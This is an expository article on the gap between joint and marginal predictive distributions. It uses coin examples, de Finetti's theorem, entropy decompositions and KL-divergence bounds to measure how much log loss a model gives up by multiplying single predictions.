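# Joint and marginal predictive uncertainty: why multiplying single predictions misstates what a model does not know

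## One prediction, many predictions and two kinds of uncertainty

A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to outcomes, usually one at a time, such as the chance that an email is spam or that a scan contains a tumour. The distribution for one outcome at one input is a *marginal prediction*. A *joint prediction* is a distribution over several outcomes together, including how they depend on one another, so it also gives the probability that all ten scans in a set contain a tumour. Multiplying the marginal predictions gives the joint prediction if the outcomes are independent. When the model's parameters are uncertain, the outcomes generally aren't independent, because an error in the parameters affects the predictions for all ten scans at once.

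### Two coins

Take a coin that everyone knows to be fair. Take a second coin that lands heads every time or tails every time, where the two possibilities are equally likely and nobody knows which one holds. Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, use this pair to explain why they test neural networks on several predictions at once. For a single toss, the right prediction is 50:50 for either coin. For two tosses of the fair coin, the joint prediction is:

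| Fair coin | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First toss tails | 0.25 | 0.25 |

And for two tosses of the fixed coin:

| Fixed coin | Second toss heads | Second toss tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss heads | 0.5 | 0 |
| First toss tails | 0 | 0.5 |

Every row and every column adds up to 0.5 in both tables, which is just the marginal prediction again. Now toss once and suppose it comes up heads. The new probability of heads on the second toss is the joint probability of two heads divided by the probability of the first:

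$$P(Y_2 = H \mid Y_1 = H) = \frac{P(Y_1 = H,\, Y_2 = H)}{P(Y_1 = H)}.$$

For the fair coin, the probability of heads on the second toss given heads on the first is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, the same as before the first toss. For the fixed coin, it is 0.5/0.5 = 1. One toss of the fixed coin reveals how every later toss will land, while even a thousand tosses of the fair coin would leave the next one just as uncertain.

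The same contrast arises when the odds are not 50:50. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters. One is certain that a coin has a 2/3 chance of heads on each toss. The other gives probability 2/3 to a coin that always lands heads and 1/3 to a coin that always lands tails. Both give tails a probability of 1/3 on the next toss. For ten tails in a row, the first forecaster's probability is $(1/3)^{10}$, about 1 in 59,000, while the second's is still 1/3.

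Most real uncertainty falls between these extremes. Suppose a third coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. A single toss is still 50:50, but two tosses match more often than they differ. The probability is 1/3 for two heads, 1/3 for two tails, and 1/6 for each of the two mixed results. After one head, the probability of another rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so the first toss is informative but far from decisive.

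### A rabbit, a duck and a neural network

The same ambiguity arises in image classification. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) gives the example of a network that predicts whether a random person would call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If the network outputs 0.5 for each, there could be two reasons. Half of people may see a rabbit and half a duck, in which case no number of extra labelled drawings would change the prediction. Or almost everyone may agree on the animal, but the training data held too few similar drawings for the network to learn which one they would name.

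A joint prediction about how two people will label the same drawing can separate the cases. If the drawing is ambiguous, the right joint prediction is the fair coin's table, with "rabbit" and "duck" in place of heads and tails, and the first person's answer doesn't help predict the second's. If people all agree and only the data are lacking, the right joint prediction is the fixed coin's table, and the first answer determines the second. A drawing can also be both somewhat ambiguous and unfamiliar, like the third coin. Osband and colleagues add that the same point applies to inputs that differ. Two different drawings in the same unfamiliar style are an example, since whatever the training data failed to settle about the style affects both.

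A conventional network cannot express the difference. It outputs one set of probabilities per image, and the obvious way to get a joint prediction is to multiply these single predictions. For this drawing, multiplying always produces the fair coin's table, so anyone who multiplies is in effect assuming that the drawing is ambiguous.

### Multiply then average, or average then multiply

Some notation makes it easier to see where the dependence comes from. Let $D$ be the training data, $\theta$ the model's parameters (in a neural network, its weights), $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the new inputs and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ their outcomes. For any particular $\theta$, the model gives each outcome its own distribution $p(y \mid x, \theta)$. The trouble is that nobody knows $\theta$. Bayes' rule combines a prior distribution $p(\theta)$ with the data into the *posterior*, which is the distribution over parameters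 after seeing the data:

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

The *posterior predictive* is the prediction that results from averaging over the posterior. For one outcome it is

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta,$$

and for several outcomes it is

$$p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_n, D) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

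(Some of the literature uses "joint" differently: Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, mean by it the distribution of inputs and labels together, $p(x, y \mid D)$, whereas here it always means several outcomes at given inputs.)

The joint formula multiplies first and averages afterwards. A *product prediction* reverses the order. It takes the marginal predictions, already averaged, and multiplies those:

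$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid x_i, D).$$

For the fixed coin, $\theta$ is either 1 or 0. The probability of two heads is ½(1 × 1) + ½(0 × 0) = ½ if we multiply before averaging over $\theta$, but ½ × ½ = ¼ if we average first. The order would make no difference if the posterior put all its probability on a single value of $\theta$, so in this setup all of the dependence between flips comes from uncertainty about $\theta$.

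A cruder option, the *plug-in prediction*, treats one fitted value $\hat\theta$ as the truth. For one outcome it is $p(y \mid x, \hat\theta)$, and for several it is $\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat\theta)$. An ordinary trained network gives this kind of prediction. For several outcomes it is always a product, but generally not the product of the posterior predictives. Someone who plugs in "always heads" for the fixed coin predicts heads with certainty, which is wrong even for a single toss. Averaging over the posterior corrects the single-toss prediction, but multiplying the resulting marginals discards the dependence between tosses that the averaging shows.

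### De Finetti's theorem

The setup so far assumed a $\theta$, and one might suspect that the dependence is an artefact of assuming it. A theorem of the Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti says otherwise. A sequence of outcomes is *exchangeable* if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items, so that heads-heads-tails is exactly as probable as tails-heads-heads:

$$P(Y_1, \dots, Y_n) = P(Y_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Y_{\pi(n)})$$

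for every $n$ and every reordering $\pi$. The theorem states that an infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like independent draws from one distribution, given some unknown quantity. In symbols, there is a $\theta$ with a distribution $\mu$ such that

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(y_i \mid \theta)\; \mu(d\theta).$$

This has the same form as the joint posterior predictive, with $\mu$ in place of the posterior. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem* states that $\mu$ is also unique.

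De Finetti first published the result in 1930. *La prévision* (de Finetti, 1937) set out the mathematics together with the philosophy behind it, which holds that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief and that there are no objective chances for those beliefs to be right or wrong about. The theorem is useful on this view because a person who thinks only that the order of the tosses is irrelevant may calculate as though the coin had a true bias that they are unsure about.

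The theorem applies even when nobody has set a hidden bias, as an urn shows. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. The chance of two reds is ½ × ⅔ = ⅓, and the chance of red then blue is ½ × ⅓ = ⅙. These probabilities match those for the third coin, whose bias could be anything, and the match continues for any number of draws. The $\theta$ that the theorem supplies is the long-run fraction of reds, which the draws themselves determine. Mittal, Li and colleagues (2025) rely on this fact in *Architectural and Inferential Inductive Biases For Exchangeable Sequence Modeling*. Since the whole infinite sequence fixes $\theta$, they treat uncertainty about $\theta$ as uncertainty about outcomes that nobody has observed yet.

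The theorem requires an infinite sequence and holds only approximately for finite ones. For example, if one red card and one black card are shuffled and turned over, both orders are equally likely and each card has a 50% chance of being red, but the colours always differ, so their covariance is negative. No mixture of independent draws can produce this, because in a mixture the covariance between two such outcomes equals the variance of $p(\text{red} \mid \theta)$ across values of $\theta$, which can't be negative. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives an error bound proportional to $m^2/N$ for $m$ outcomes out of $N$, so the theorem is nearly exact for a few outcomes from a long sequence.

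In supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples, each item in the sequence is an input paired with its label. Osband and colleagues point out that if the pairs are exchangeable, they are independent draws given some unknown object, which the researchers take to be the function linking inputs to labels. Outcomes can therefore be independent given the truth but dependent for anyone who doesn't know it, because a probability is relative to what someone knows. Wen and colleagues make the same observation about an unknown environment, where not knowing the environment creates dependence between future observations that would otherwise be independent. When the inputs differ, one outcome can also make the other less likely. The theorem as stated doesn't cover data whose order carries information, such as daily temperatures.

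### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Each coin is a pure case of one of two standard kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from randomness in the outcomes and remains however much data we see. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. In the notation above, $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ represents aleatoric uncertainty and $p(\theta \mid D)$ represents epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) describes how averaging over $\theta$ includes epistemic uncertainty in predictions, adding to the spread that $p(y \mid x, \theta)$ would have even if $\theta$ were known perfectly.

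The usual way to put numbers on this uses entropy, $H$, the average of minus the logarithm of an outcome's probability. The entropy of a marginal prediction splits into two terms:

$$H[Y \mid x, D] = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H[Y \mid x, \theta]\big] + I[Y; \theta \mid x, D].$$

The first term is the average entropy that would remain if one knew $\theta$, and it measures aleatoric uncertainty. The second, the mutual information between outcome and parameters, measures epistemic uncertainty. All three coins have the same total, ln 2 or about 0.693 *nats* (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). This total is all aleatoric for the fair coin, all epistemic for the fixed coin, and split into 0.5 aleatoric and 0.193 epistemic for the coin of unknown bias. One cannot recover these splits from the prediction "50:50", which gives only the total.

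The same is true of measurements. In an example from Mittal and colleagues, an outcome is normally distributed around $\theta$ with variance $\tau^2$, and the posterior for $\theta$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$. The marginal prediction has variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$, so a large $\sigma$ with a small $\tau$ can give the same prediction as a small $\sigma$ with a large $\tau$. The joint prediction for two outcomes distinguishes these cases because the covariance between the outcomes is $\sigma^2$.

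The definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are less settled than the formulas suggest. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the two words for far more than two concepts. One problem is that aleatoric uncertainty "remains however much data one sees" only for a fixed description of the problem. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce it. For example, a coin toss is less random to someone who has filmed the throw.

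The phrase "more data" also needs qualifying. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two possible inputs and a hidden fair bit. Labels at the first input are coin flips independent of the bit, while every label at the second input equals the bit. All the training data come from the first input. The mutual information at the second input therefore stays at ln 2 however large the training set is, although a single label from the second input would reduce it to zero. Young concludes that reducibility depends on how one collects data as well as on the uncertainty itself. That seems right, so "more data could reduce it" is better read as "some data could". The joint prediction handles Young's case correctly, because two labels at the second input must agree and so have the same table as the fixed coin.

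The two terms are also hard to estimate. Aldomà and colleagues trained five networks on small photographs of objects and animals, then tested them on a mixture of such photographs and pictures of house numbers. The estimated epistemic term rose along with the aleatoric one, so the two estimates were not separate signals. The entropy identity is exact for any distribution over $\theta$, but five networks only roughly approximate a posterior.

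### Log loss and calibration

*Log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened. For one outcome it is $-\ln \hat p(y \mid x)$, where the hat marks a model's prediction, and for several it is the *joint log loss*, $-\ln \hat p(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_n)$. Lower is better. A 50:50 forecast has a log loss of 0.693 nats on any single toss of any of the three coins, so marginal log loss is the same for a forecaster who understands the coins and one who has mixed them up, while joint log loss can differ. If the fixed coin lands heads twice, the joint log loss is 0.693 nats for its own table and 1.386 for the product prediction. The opposite mistake, using the fixed coin's table for the fair coin, is worse because it gives probability zero to a mixed result, which happens half the time and makes the loss infinite.

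*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For yes-or-no outcomes, a model is calibrated if

$$P\big(Y = 1 \mid \hat p(X) = q\big) = q$$

for every probability $q$ that it states, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Picture a bag of 1,000 fixed coins, half of them all-heads and half all-tails, and a forecaster who can't see which is which. The forecaster says 0.5 for each coin, tosses each of them once, and gets 500 heads: perfect calibration. Then the forecaster multiplies, states a probability of 0.25 that a coin will land heads on both of two tosses, and expects about 250 coins to do so. The number that do is 500.

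## How much is lost by multiplying single predictions

The forecaster with the bag of 1,000 fixed coins got every single prediction right and still expected half as many double heads as there were. Joint log loss puts a size on this kind of mistake for any model and any number of outcomes. Let $m$ be the number of future outcomes, write $y_{1:m}$ for $y_1, \dots, y_m$, and leave the inputs out of the notation to keep the formulas short. A forecaster with training data $D$ can choose between three predictions:

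| Prediction | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in product | $\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid \hat\theta)$ | All uncertainty about $\theta$ |
| Product of posterior predictives | $\prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid D)$ | Dependence between outcomes |
| Joint posterior predictive | $\int \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$ | Nothing, if the model and prior are right |

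### Gibbs' inequality

Suppose a forecaster believes the joint posterior predictive, $p$ for short, but announces some other distribution $q$. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the extra log loss to expect is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[-\ln q(Y_{1:m})] - \mathbb{E}_p[-\ln p(Y_{1:m})] = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln \frac{p(Y_{1:m})}{q(Y_{1:m})}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

This is the *KL divergence* (for Kullback–Leibler) from $p$ to $q$. Gibbs' inequality states that it is never negative, and that it is zero only if $q$ and $p$ are the same distribution. The proof is short. For every positive $t$, $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Setting $t = q/p$ gives

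$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln \frac{q}{p}\right] \le \mathbb{E}_p\left[\frac{q}{p} - 1\right] \le 1 - 1 = 0,$$

and changing the sign gives the inequality. So for someone who believes the model and the prior, no prediction has a lower expected log loss than the joint posterior predictive. Wen and colleagues use this divergence to compare learning systems. They note that it ranks the systems exactly as joint log loss does, because the two differ by an amount that doesn't depend on the system.

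### Wrong marginals and missing dependence

Gibbs' inequality shows that both products lose something but not how much, or why. Take any product $\prod_i q_i(y_i)$, and let $p_i$ be the marginal of $p$ for outcome $i$. Then

$$\ln \frac{p(y_{1:m})}{\prod_i q_i(y_i)} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ln \frac{p_i(y_i)}{q_i(y_i)} + \ln \frac{p(y_{1:m})}{\prod_i p_i(y_i)},$$

since the $p_i$ cancel. Averaging both sides under $p$ splits the excess loss in two:

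$$\mathrm{KL}\Big(p \,\Big\|\, \prod_i q_i\Big) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, q_i) + \mathrm{TC}(p).$$

The sum is the loss from wrong marginals. The remaining term, $\mathrm{TC}(p) = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \prod_i p_i)$, is the *total correlation*. It is zero only if the outcomes are independent, and it doesn't depend on $q$. The plug-in product generally has both losses. The product of posterior predictives has the right marginals, so its only loss is the total correlation, which is the smallest loss any product can have.

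The floor has a simple connection to epistemic uncertainty. Total correlation equals the sum of the outcomes' separate entropies minus their joint entropy, and outcomes are independent given $\theta$. For repeated outcomes at one input, this gives

$$\mathrm{TC} = m\, I[Y; \theta \mid D] - I[Y_{1:m}; \theta \mid D].$$

The first information term is the epistemic part of a single prediction's entropy, which multiplying counts once for every outcome. The subtracted term is the information that all $m$ outcomes together would give about $\theta$. With the fixed coin, both quantities are $\ln 2$ because one toss reveals everything, so the loss is $(m-1)\ln 2$. With the fair coin, both are zero. For the coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the loss is 0.057 nats for two tosses and 1.08 nats for ten. As $m$ grows, the information the outcomes give about $\theta$ usually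 grows much more slowly than $m$, so the loss per outcome approaches the epistemic term.

### Ten heads in a row

The coin of unknown bias also shows where those 1.08 nats come from. Under a uniform prior, the probability of heads after $s$ heads in $k$ tosses is $(s+1)/(k+2)$, known as Laplace's rule. The rule adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the count. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), which compares language models' predictions with both Bayesian and plug-in ones, notes that this add-one smoothing is itself a posterior predictive.

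Before any tosses, the joint probability of ten heads is

$$\int_0^1 \theta^{10}\, d\theta = \frac{1}{11} = \frac12 \times \frac23 \times \frac34 \times \cdots \times \frac{10}{11}.$$

The marginal probability of heads is 1/2 for each toss, so the product prediction is $(1/2)^{10} = 1/1024$, about 93 times smaller than the joint probability. They differ because each fraction on the right is Laplace's rule applied after one more head, while multiplying the marginals uses 1/2 for all ten tosses, as if nine heads in a row had no bearing on the tenth.

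The product is sometimes better than the joint prediction. For a particular sequence with five heads and five tails, the product gives 1/1024 and the joint prediction gives 1/2772. The product gives the higher probability whenever there are between three and seven heads, which happens 5 times in 11 under the uniform prior. It gains at most 1.0 nat in those cases, but loses 4.5 nats with ten heads or ten tails. Averaged over all cases, it loses 1.08 nats.

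The same factorization is available for any joint distribution. By the chain rule of probability,

$$p(y_{1:m} \mid D) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(y_i \mid y_{1:i-1}, D),$$

so a joint prediction is a series of single predictions, each updated on the outcomes before it. Nobody has to wait for the outcomes. The formula commits the forecaster in advance to how each possible run of outcomes would change the next prediction, and autoregressive sequence models generate their output in just this way. Mittal and colleagues take the logarithm of the chain rule and show that the expected gap between the joint prediction and the product is

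$$\mathrm{TC} = \sum_{i=2}^{m} I[Y_i; Y_{1:i-1} \mid D].$$

Each term measures how much the earlier outcomes would have improved the next prediction. If the outcomes are exchangeable, the terms never decrease with $i$, because there are more earlier outcomes to learn from. This is why the loss from multiplying single predictions accumulates over long runs.

Wen and colleagues prove a related result for systems that predict one outcome at a time from a stream of data and update their parameters using only the current parameter values and the newest example. If such a system's remaining single predictions lose at most $\varepsilon$ nats in total compared with exact Bayesian ones, its parameters must retain all but $\varepsilon$ nats of the information that past data carry about the remaining outcomes jointly. A system that has to keep learning therefore needs the information behind a joint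 prediction, even if it is scored only on single predictions.

### Normal outcomes with an unknown mean

A normal model allows exact answers for any amount of past data. Suppose the outcomes are normal around an unknown mean $\theta$ with known variance $\tau^2$. The forecaster has seen $n$ of them, with average $\bar y$, and starts from a flat prior, under which all values of $\theta$ are equally plausible. The posterior for $\theta$ is then normal with mean $\bar y$ and variance $\tau^2/n$. All three predictions centre every future outcome on $\bar y$ and differ only in the spread:

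| Prediction | Variance of each outcome | Covariance of any two |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in product | $\tau^2$ | 0 |
| Product of posterior predictives | $\tau^2(1 + 1/n)$ | 0 |
| Joint posterior predictive | $\tau^2(1 + 1/n)$ | $\tau^2/n$ |

For two $m$-dimensional normal distributions with the same centre and covariance matrices $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$, the KL divergence is

$$\tfrac12\left[\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma'^{-1}\Sigma) - m + \ln\frac{\det \Sigma'}{\det \Sigma}\right].$$

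The joint prediction's covariance matrix has variance $\tau^2(1 + m/n)$ in the direction where all outcomes move together and $\tau^2$ in every other direction. Its determinant is therefore $\tau^{2m}(1 + m/n)$, and the excess losses come out as

$$L_{\text{plug-in}} = \tfrac12\left[\frac{m}{n} - \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)\right], \qquad L_{\text{product}} = \tfrac12\left[m \ln\left(1 + \frac1n\right) - \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)\right].$$

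Mittal and colleagues derive the formula for the product under a normal prior, where the ratio of the posterior variance to $\tau^2$ takes the place of $1/n$. With ten past observations the losses in nats are:

| Future outcomes | Plug-in product | Product of posterior predictives | Recovered by correct marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0023 | 0 | 0.0023 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 3.80 | 3.57 | 0.23 |
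| 1,000 | 47.7 | 45.3 | 2.3 |

The plug-in prediction is almost perfect for a single outcome, but over a hundred outcomes it loses 3.80 nats relative to the joint prediction, so the joint prediction typically gives what happens about 45 times as much probability. Averaging over the posterior and then multiplying recovers only 0.23 nats. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the plug-in loses close to $m^2/4n^2$ and the product of the averaged predictions loses close to $m(m-1)/4n^2$. Correct marginals therefore recover about $1/m$ of the plug-in's loss, which is the only part that evaluating models on single predictions would show.

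The plug-in and the joint prediction give the same distribution for how the hundred outcomes scatter around their own average, but different distributions for the average itself. The standard deviation of the average is $0.10\tau$ under the plug-in and $0.33\tau$ under the joint prediction, so the plug-in's intervals for the average are too narrow and contain it far less often than they should.

A posterior predictive based on $k$ observations loses an average of $\tfrac12\ln(1 + 1/k)$ nats on the next outcome, relative to a forecaster who knows $\theta$ exactly. In the joint prediction, $k$ rises by one with each outcome, so by the chain rule the total loss is the sum of these terms from $k = n$ to $k = n + m - 1$. The sum telescopes to $\tfrac12 \ln(1 + m/n)$, or 1.20 nats in the example. In the product, $k$ stays at 10, so the total loss is $100 \times \tfrac12\ln 1.1$, or 4.77 nats. On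 the hundredth outcome, the joint prediction loses 0.005 nats, while the product still loses 0.048.

Using a point estimate therefore does little harm compared with failing to update it. A forecaster who plugs in the average but recomputes it after each outcome loses 1.22 nats relative to someone who knows $\theta$, only 0.02 more than the full joint prediction. A forecaster who keeps the original average throughout loses 5.00 nats. Multiplying the recomputed predictions together by the chain rule also gives a proper joint distribution, although not quite an exchangeable one.

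The losses in the table also grow without bound, which happens only when predictions treat the outcomes as independent. Wen and colleagues show that if a joint prediction comes from an approximate posterior, then under certain regularity conditions, as $m$ grows, its excess loss approaches the KL divergence from the exact posterior to the approximate one. An approximation with roughly the right spread therefore has a bounded excess loss however many outcomes there are. A plug-in amounts to an approximate posterior with all its weight on one point, so the divergence is infinite whenever the exact posterior is spread over a continuum.

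### Models with many parameters

For a well-behaved model with $d$ parameters, the plug-in's loss is approximately $d$ times the loss for one unknown mean:

$$L_{\text{plug-in}} \approx \frac{d}{2}\left[\frac{m}{n} - \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)\right].$$

With enough data, the log-likelihood is close to quadratic around its peak. One can then rotate and rescale the parameters so that each behaves like the unknown mean of a separate normal sample, and the total loss is the sum of the losses for each parameter. The formula gives a loss of 0.15 nats per parameter when there are as many outcomes to predict as already observed, and 0.0023 nats when there are a tenth as many.

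*Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* (2015) derives the logarithmic part, $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln\{(n+m)/n\}$ for $m$ future outcomes and $n$ past ones, and proves that the Bayesian prediction beats the plug-in by an amount that doesn't vanish as the samples grow. For one outcome ahead, the advantage is only of order $1/n^2$. Aslan (2006) explains why in *Asymptotically minimax Bayes predictive densities*. For a single future outcome, the plug-in and every Bayesian prediction with a smooth, positive prior have the same leading term in their expected loss, $d/2n$. Their losses differ only in the terms of order $1/n^2$, which depend on the finer shape of the likelihood. The approximation above ignores that shape, so it is inaccurate when $m$ is 1 and much more accurate when $m$ is comparable to $n$.

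Whether averaging over the posterior helps predict a single outcome also depends on the family of distributions. *Asymptotic Properties of Bayesian Predictive Densities* (2015) reports that some prediction beats the plug-in for large samples unless a certain curvature of the family is zero. It is zero for a single coin toss. An average of two coin-toss distributions is another coin-toss distribution, so plugging in the posterior mean of $\theta$ already gives the exact marginal. An average of two normal distributions with different means is not normal with the original variance. For two or more coin tosses, plugging in the posterior mean generally doesn't give the exact joint distribution, because an average of two product distributions is generally not a product distribution.

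The approximation assumes that the sample is large compared with the number of parameters, that different parameter values give different predictions, that the true value lies inside the parameter space and not on its edge, and that new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. Large neural networks may violate all of these conditions. They often have more weights than training examples. Swapping two hidden units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function, so many separate peaks of the posterior describe the same function, and some directions in weight space have no effect on the predictions at all. For a network with a million weights trained on 60,000 images, the formula gives the plug-in a loss of 69 nats on 1,000 new images, but there is no good reason to believe that number. The split into wrong marginals and total correlation needs none of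 these conditions, so it is exact for neural networks too.

### Aitchison's comparison

Statisticians had a version of this debate long before neural networks. They usually used the plug-in until John Aitchison compared it with the posterior predictive in a 1975 paper on goodness of prediction fit. He scored a prediction by its *risk* at the true parameter value, which is the KL divergence from the true distribution to the predicted one, averaged over the data sets that value might produce.

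*Admissible predictive density estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) gives two results. The first, which again follows from Gibbs' inequality, is that for any proper prior, the posterior predictive has the lowest risk averaged over parameter values drawn from that prior. The second doesn't depend on a prior being right. For a normal distribution with unknown mean, the flat-prior posterior predictive has lower risk than the plug-in whatever the true mean is. In the example with ten past observations and a hundred future ones, the plug-in's risk is 5.00 and the posterior predictive's is 1.20 for every $\theta$. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) gives the general form of the better prediction, which adds the variance of the estimate to the variance of the new observation. Kuboki warns that the plug-in can make the predicted spread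 far too small.

The flat prior turned out not to be the best choice either. George and colleagues recount how Komaki proved in 2001 that with three or more unknown means, a prior that favours means near some chosen point gives lower risk everywhere. The gain is largest when the true means are near that point and fades with distance. This parallels Charles Stein's famous discovery that the sample average is not the best estimate of three or more means. An identity links the two problems:

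$$R(\mu, \hat p_U) - R(\mu, \hat p_\pi) = \frac12 \int_{v_w}^{v_x} \frac{1}{v^2}\left[Q_v(\mu, \hat\mu_U) - Q_v(\mu, \hat\mu_\pi)\right] dv.$$

The left side is the difference in prediction risk between the flat prior $U$ and another prior $\pi$. On the right, $Q_v$ is the expected squared error in estimating the means from an observation with variance $v$. For $n$ past and $m$ future outcomes, the limits are $v_x = \tau^2/n$ and $v_w = \tau^2/(n+m)$, so the integral, a continuous form of the chain rule, adds up the estimation advantage at every sample size from $n$ to $n + m$.

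Brown and colleagues also prove that in the normal problem every *admissible* prediction, meaning one that no other prediction matches everywhere and beats somewhere, comes from averaging over some prior, possibly one that doesn't integrate to 1. So people can reasonably disagree about which prior to use here, but they have no case for skipping the averaging. *An Entropy-Energy Identity for Predictive Kullback-Leibler Regret in Infinitely Divisible Location Models* (2026) studies the flat prior in a wider class of models, where the noise need not be normal.

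The joint prediction does not have lower risk at every parameter value in every model. *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026) compares the joint prediction for two or more tosses of a coin with the product that plugs in the posterior mean, and states that the joint prediction has lower risk for every bias strictly between 0 and 1. This fails when, for example, the prior is uniform, the coin is fair, and the forecaster has seen one toss. Over the next two tosses, the joint prediction then has an expected log loss of 1.517 nats and the plug-in has 1.504, because the tosses are independent given the coin's bias, as the plug-in assumes, and the posterior mean is not far from that bias. The joint prediction does have lower risk when averaged over the prior, and the gap then equals the KL divergence from the joint prediction to the plug-in.

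The loss also depends on the choice of estimate. If a forecaster plugs in the observed frequency of heads, a sample that is all heads gives tails a probability of zero, and the first tail then makes the log loss infinite. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) finds that, for a coin with a 30% chance of heads, this plug-in's expected loss is infinite at every sample size, because a one-sided sample is always possible. With ten tosses, the probability of such a sample is about 3%. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) gives the same warning but also finds that for large samples the plug-in and the posterior predictive are usually close, even if the model is wrong. Both points fit the formulas above, in which the loss goes to zero if $n$ grows and $m$ stays fixed.

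### When the prior or the model is wrong

The main objection to this argument is that Gibbs' inequality takes the forecaster's beliefs as given. It shows that, under those beliefs, announcing anything other than their own joint prediction has a higher expected log loss, but it doesn't show that the beliefs are accurate. Someone who is sure that a fair coin always lands on the same side, but not which side, risks the infinite joint log loss of the earlier example, whereas multiplying their marginals would give exactly the right joint prediction.

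That forecaster gave the truth no weight, but even a small weight limits the excess log loss. If the posterior gives probability $w$ to the true parameter $\theta^*$, the joint prediction is an average that includes $w \prod_i p(y_i \mid \theta^*)$, so its log loss exceeds that of someone who knows $\theta^*$ by at most $-\ln w$. With a weight of one in a thousand, the excess is at most 6.9 nats, whether there are ten outcomes or ten million. By contrast, if the marginals are wrong, the excess loss of their product typically grows in proportion to the number of outcomes, $m$.

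For coins there is an even stronger guarantee, which needs no assumptions about how the tosses arise. With a uniform prior, the joint probability of any sequence with $k$ heads in $m$ tosses is

$$\frac{1}{(m+1)\binom{m}{k}}.$$

No fixed bias, even one chosen with hindsight, can assign that sequence a probability above $1/\binom{m}{k}$, because all the sequences with $k$ heads are equally probable under it and their probabilities add up to at most 1. So the joint prediction is never more than $\ln(m+1)$ nats worse than the best fixed bias. For 1,000 tosses, this limit is again 6.9 nats, while the product of the prior marginals, which assigns 1/2 to every toss, can be 693 nats worse than the best fixed bias.

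These arguments compare the joint prediction with the best parameter value in the model. If the model is wrong, even that value may predict badly, and a plug-in can sometimes do better than the Bayesian prediction. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, study a plug-in that is refitted after every outcome, for one-parameter families such as the Poisson distribution. Over $n$ outcomes, its excess loss relative to the best parameter grows as

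$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{\text{actual variance}}{\text{variance under the best parameter}} \cdot \ln n,$$

while the Bayesian prediction's excess grows as $\tfrac12 \ln n$ under suitable conditions, whatever the actual variance is. If the model is right, the ratio is 1 and the two are nearly equal. But suppose someone fits a Poisson distribution to a count that is always 4. The estimate is exactly 4 after a single observation and never moves again, so the refitted plug-in stops losing anything, and the Bayesian forecaster goes on paying for uncertainty about a mean that doesn't vary. With counts three times as variable as the model allows, the refitted plug-in does three times worse than the Bayesian.

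A similar calculation is possible for the three predictions in the normal example. Let $r$ be the ratio of the actual variance to the assumed $\tau^2$. The plug-in's expected loss relative to the joint prediction becomes

$$\tfrac12\left[\frac{rm}{n} - \ln\left(1 + \frac{m}{n}\right)\right].$$

For ten past and a hundred future outcomes, the joint prediction's advantage over the plug-in is 8.80 nats if the actual variance is double what the forecaster assumed. The advantage falls to zero when the actual variance is about a quarter of the assumed variance, and below that the plug-in predicts better. The joint prediction's advantage over the product of posterior predictives stays at 3.57 nats for every $r$. This holds even if the outcomes aren't normal, as long as the past and future outcomes form an exchangeable sequence with finite variance, because both predictions then have the same expected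 squared-error term and differ only in their determinants. So the case for averaging over $\theta$ depends on getting the noise roughly right, but once the forecaster has averaged, keeping the dependence between outcomes helps in this model even if the assumed noise is wrong.

The joint prediction can do worse than the product of the single predictions when the outcomes are not exchangeable. If they strictly alternate between one assumed standard deviation above the mean and one below, the average of the next hundred is exactly the average of the last ten. The shared error that the joint prediction allows for then never appears, and the product scores better by about 1 nat. Milder departures from the model are less of a problem. *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions* proves its result in favour of the Bayesian prediction for cases where the truth lies slightly outside the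 model.

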